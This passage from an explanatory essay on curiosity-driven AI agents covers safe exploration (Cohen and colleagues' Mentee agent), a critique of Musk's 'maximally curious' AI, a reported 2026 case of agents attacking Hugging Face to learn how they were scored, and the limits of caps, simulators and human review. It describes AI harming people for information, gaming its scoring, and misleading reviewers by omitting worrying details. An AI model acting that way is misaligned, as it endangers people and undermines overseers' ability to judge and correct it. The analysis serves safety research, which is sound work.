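AIXI escapes the theorem because it can decide that it has explored enough. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, one action always pays 0.5. The other pays nothing at first but may start to pay 1 at some unknown time. The agent thinks there is a 25% chance that it pays already and a 50% chance that it never will. Rewards count for 10% less with each step of delay. Trying the doubtful action at the start is worth

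0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5875,

which is more than 0.5, so the agent should explore. If the action still pays nothing at step 100, the agent is about 99% sure that it never will, and another try is worth at most 0.46. The agent therefore gives up. It will miss out if the action starts to pay at step 200, but Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable given the dangers of exploring.

The theorem puts no time limit on the disaster, which could come after billions of years. It doesn't cover knowledge-seekers, which aren't trying to maximise an outside reward, or agents whose curiosity fades in time, which may never try the fatal action. It shows that testing every possibility is unsafe, however clever the agent is. It applies to any event that would show up in the agent's observations, so the disaster could also be a burned-down laboratory or a dead patient.

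### Leaving exploration to a mentor

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee that explores only by handing control to a mentor, who might be a person, and learning from what happens. It is more likely to do this when it expects to learn more from watching, either about the world or about how the mentor behaves. The rest of the time, it takes the action with the highest expected reward.

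Mentee has two proven properties, provided that it gives little weight to the very distant future. The chance that it hands control to its mentor eventually falls to zero, because its initial uncertainty and the information it can gain are both finite. It also ends up earning at least as much reward as the mentor would, and possibly more. But it may never discover something better that neither its mentor nor its own plans would lead it to try.

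Mentee was tested in a 10-by-10 grid with walls, reward dispensers and inescapable traps. An agent in a trap lost 30 points per step. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. On average over 20 runs, Mentee did better than its mentor and better than the three agents that explored on their own until they fell into traps. It handed control to the mentor on about 7% of steps.

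This is a small test with an unusually well-informed mentor, and Mentee's exploration is only as safe as the mentor. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the agent could still destroy itself while acting on its own if it draws the wrong lesson from what it has seen. They compare the arrangement to childhood, when parents try to make sure a child's mistakes cause a broken arm at worst, not a broken neck.

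### Would a curious AI keep people because they are interesting?

Elon Musk has argued that extreme curiosity would itself make an AI safe for people. When he announced his AI company xAI in July 2023, he said he wanted its AI to be "maximally curious" and to try to understand the universe. He expected such an AI to be on humanity's side because "humanity is just much more interesting than not humanity" (Fortune, 2023). He said that all the planets, moons and asteroids in the solar system combined were probably less interesting than people (earlier Fortune article, 2023). *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* quotes a fuller version, in which he also called Earth vastly more interesting than Mars. Verdict reports that he called understanding the universe the best idea he could come up with for making AI safe.

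Musk later added to the list, saying that AI should be grounded in "truth, beauty, and curiosity", according to ThePrint. The quotation site Quotewise, a weaker source, attributes to him the claim that an AI that cares about all three will care about us. Hetzner (2025), in *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity*, reports that Musk thought AI would "most likely" be good for people, and that he would want to be there to see it even if it wasn't.

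The argument that a curious AI would have reason to preserve people has some force if the AI seeks information about the real world. People are complicated, and an AI that wiped them out early would lose information it couldn't get anywhere else. The argument is weaker if the AI seeks surprise, because it would get more of that from random numbers than from people, or if it seeks learning progress, because it might prefer puzzles it made itself.

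Nate Soares replied in passing that keeping humans around is not the most efficient way to satisfy a curiosity drive. His remark points to the main gap in Musk's argument. Musk compares people with planets as they are now, but a capable AI would compare people with the most informative thing it could do with the same land, energy and materials.

Suppose a city uses as much energy as a large particle accelerator. After years of study, an AI driven only by curiosity still learns ten new things a day from the city, but it would learn fifteen from the accelerator. If all discoveries count equally, it will cut off the city's power to run the accelerator, even though the city is far more interesting than Mars. It could first make a detailed record of the city's people, in case it had more questions later.

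Even if people remained the most interesting thing available, the AI would have no reason to keep them happy or free. Scientists are interested in mice, and they keep many of them in cages. An AI that wanted to understand people might keep a few thousand of them and vary their circumstances. It might also start a war or a famine to see how people behave in one, because it already knew how they behave in ordinary times.

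Rewarding truth and beauty as well as curiosity wouldn't reliably protect people either. *Elon Musk Announces xAI* reproduces a summary by xAI that describes truth-seeking as minimising the error between what you believe and what is true. An AI can check its beliefs only against what it observes, so rewarding it for keeping errors small could make it act like Ring and Orseau's predictor, which blinds itself to avoid being wrong. Rewarding beauty might protect people better if the AI found them beautiful, but nobody knows how to write that reward. Designers have the same problem with kindness, and curiosity was supposed to let them avoid it.

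### Seeking information without curiosity

An agent doesn't need a curiosity drive to do harm while looking for information. In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents seemed to be mainly trying to learn how their work was scored, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, which Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) wrote for the AI evaluator METR and the safety organisation Redwood Research.

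This points to instrumental information-seeking, because knowing how the scoring worked could help the agents get a passing score. Curiosity alone would give an agent no special reason to investigate the scoring rather than anything else. Curiosity may also have played a part, but the finding can be explained without it. Restraints that act only on a curiosity bonus would therefore not affect behaviour like this. Restraints on what an agent may do to get information could help whether its motive is curiosity or a passing score.

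### Restraints and their limits

The simplest restraint is to cap the curiosity bonus, and a cap on the total works better than a cap on each step. Suppose finishing a task earns 100 points and ends the agent's work, and curiosity adds at most 0.1 points per step. If the agent can always find something new, it can earn more by exploring for 1,001 steps than by finishing. But if curiosity can never add more than 5 points in total, the agent will never give up more than 5 points of task reward for it.

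Even then, the cap limits only how much of its own score the agent will sacrifice. If harm to a patient doesn't reduce that score, a bonus of 0.01 is enough to make a harmful experiment worthwhile. The designers would have to subtract points for harm, which requires them to define and detect it. A tight cap also makes curiosity less useful. If the agent uses up its 5 points in the first week, the bonus can't help it with an unfamiliar problem in the second.

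Designers can also let the agent explore in a simulation, where crashing a car or poisoning a patient hurts nobody. Cohen and colleagues list this as a standard approach and give self-driving cars as the example. It works well for skills that depend on things people already understand, such as how a car handles on ice. But a simulated patient reacts to a new drug only as its programmers assumed, so the agent can't use it to find out that they were wrong. The agent might also spend its time studying the simulator's bugs. To understand the real world, it would still need real experiments for the questions nobody can answer yet, and some of those experiments are likely to be dangerous.

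Another approach lets the agent act in the real world, but only in ways it can probably undo or in situations similar to ones it already knows. A robot could test a staircase by rolling a ball down it before going near the edge. This approach depends on the agent's judgement of what it can undo, which is least reliable in unfamiliar places. If designers applied it strictly, it would also forbid much useful work that can't be undone, such as mixing two chemicals or giving a patient bad news.

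The most direct restraint is to require human approval for experiments, as hospitals and universities do for research on people. Reviewers can weigh things that the agent's reward leaves out, such as whether the subjects have agreed. Cohen and colleagues think that letting a mentor veto dangerous actions would be better than their own design if the mentor could reliably recognise those actions, but they doubt this is possible in complicated settings. A person may avoid a dangerous action only because it never occurs to them, and then fail to see the danger when an agent proposes it.

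Reviewers will also miss more dangerous experiments as the number of proposals grows. Suppose one experiment in 1,000 is dangerous and reviewers catch 99% of the dangerous ones. Out of 100,000 proposals, 100 are dangerous and about one of those gets through. A capable AI could produce 100,000 proposals quickly, and reviewers in a hurry would miss more. If the agent wants the answers badly enough, it also has a reason to learn which descriptions win approval and to leave out whatever might worry the reviewers.

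Someone also has to decide what counts as an experiment. A drug trial needs approval, but an agent can also learn a lot about people by sending slightly different emails to thousands of them and seeing who replies. Requiring approval for every such action would make the agent too slow to be of much use, but if only the obvious experiments need approval, a very curious agent has a reason to look for answers through actions that don't.
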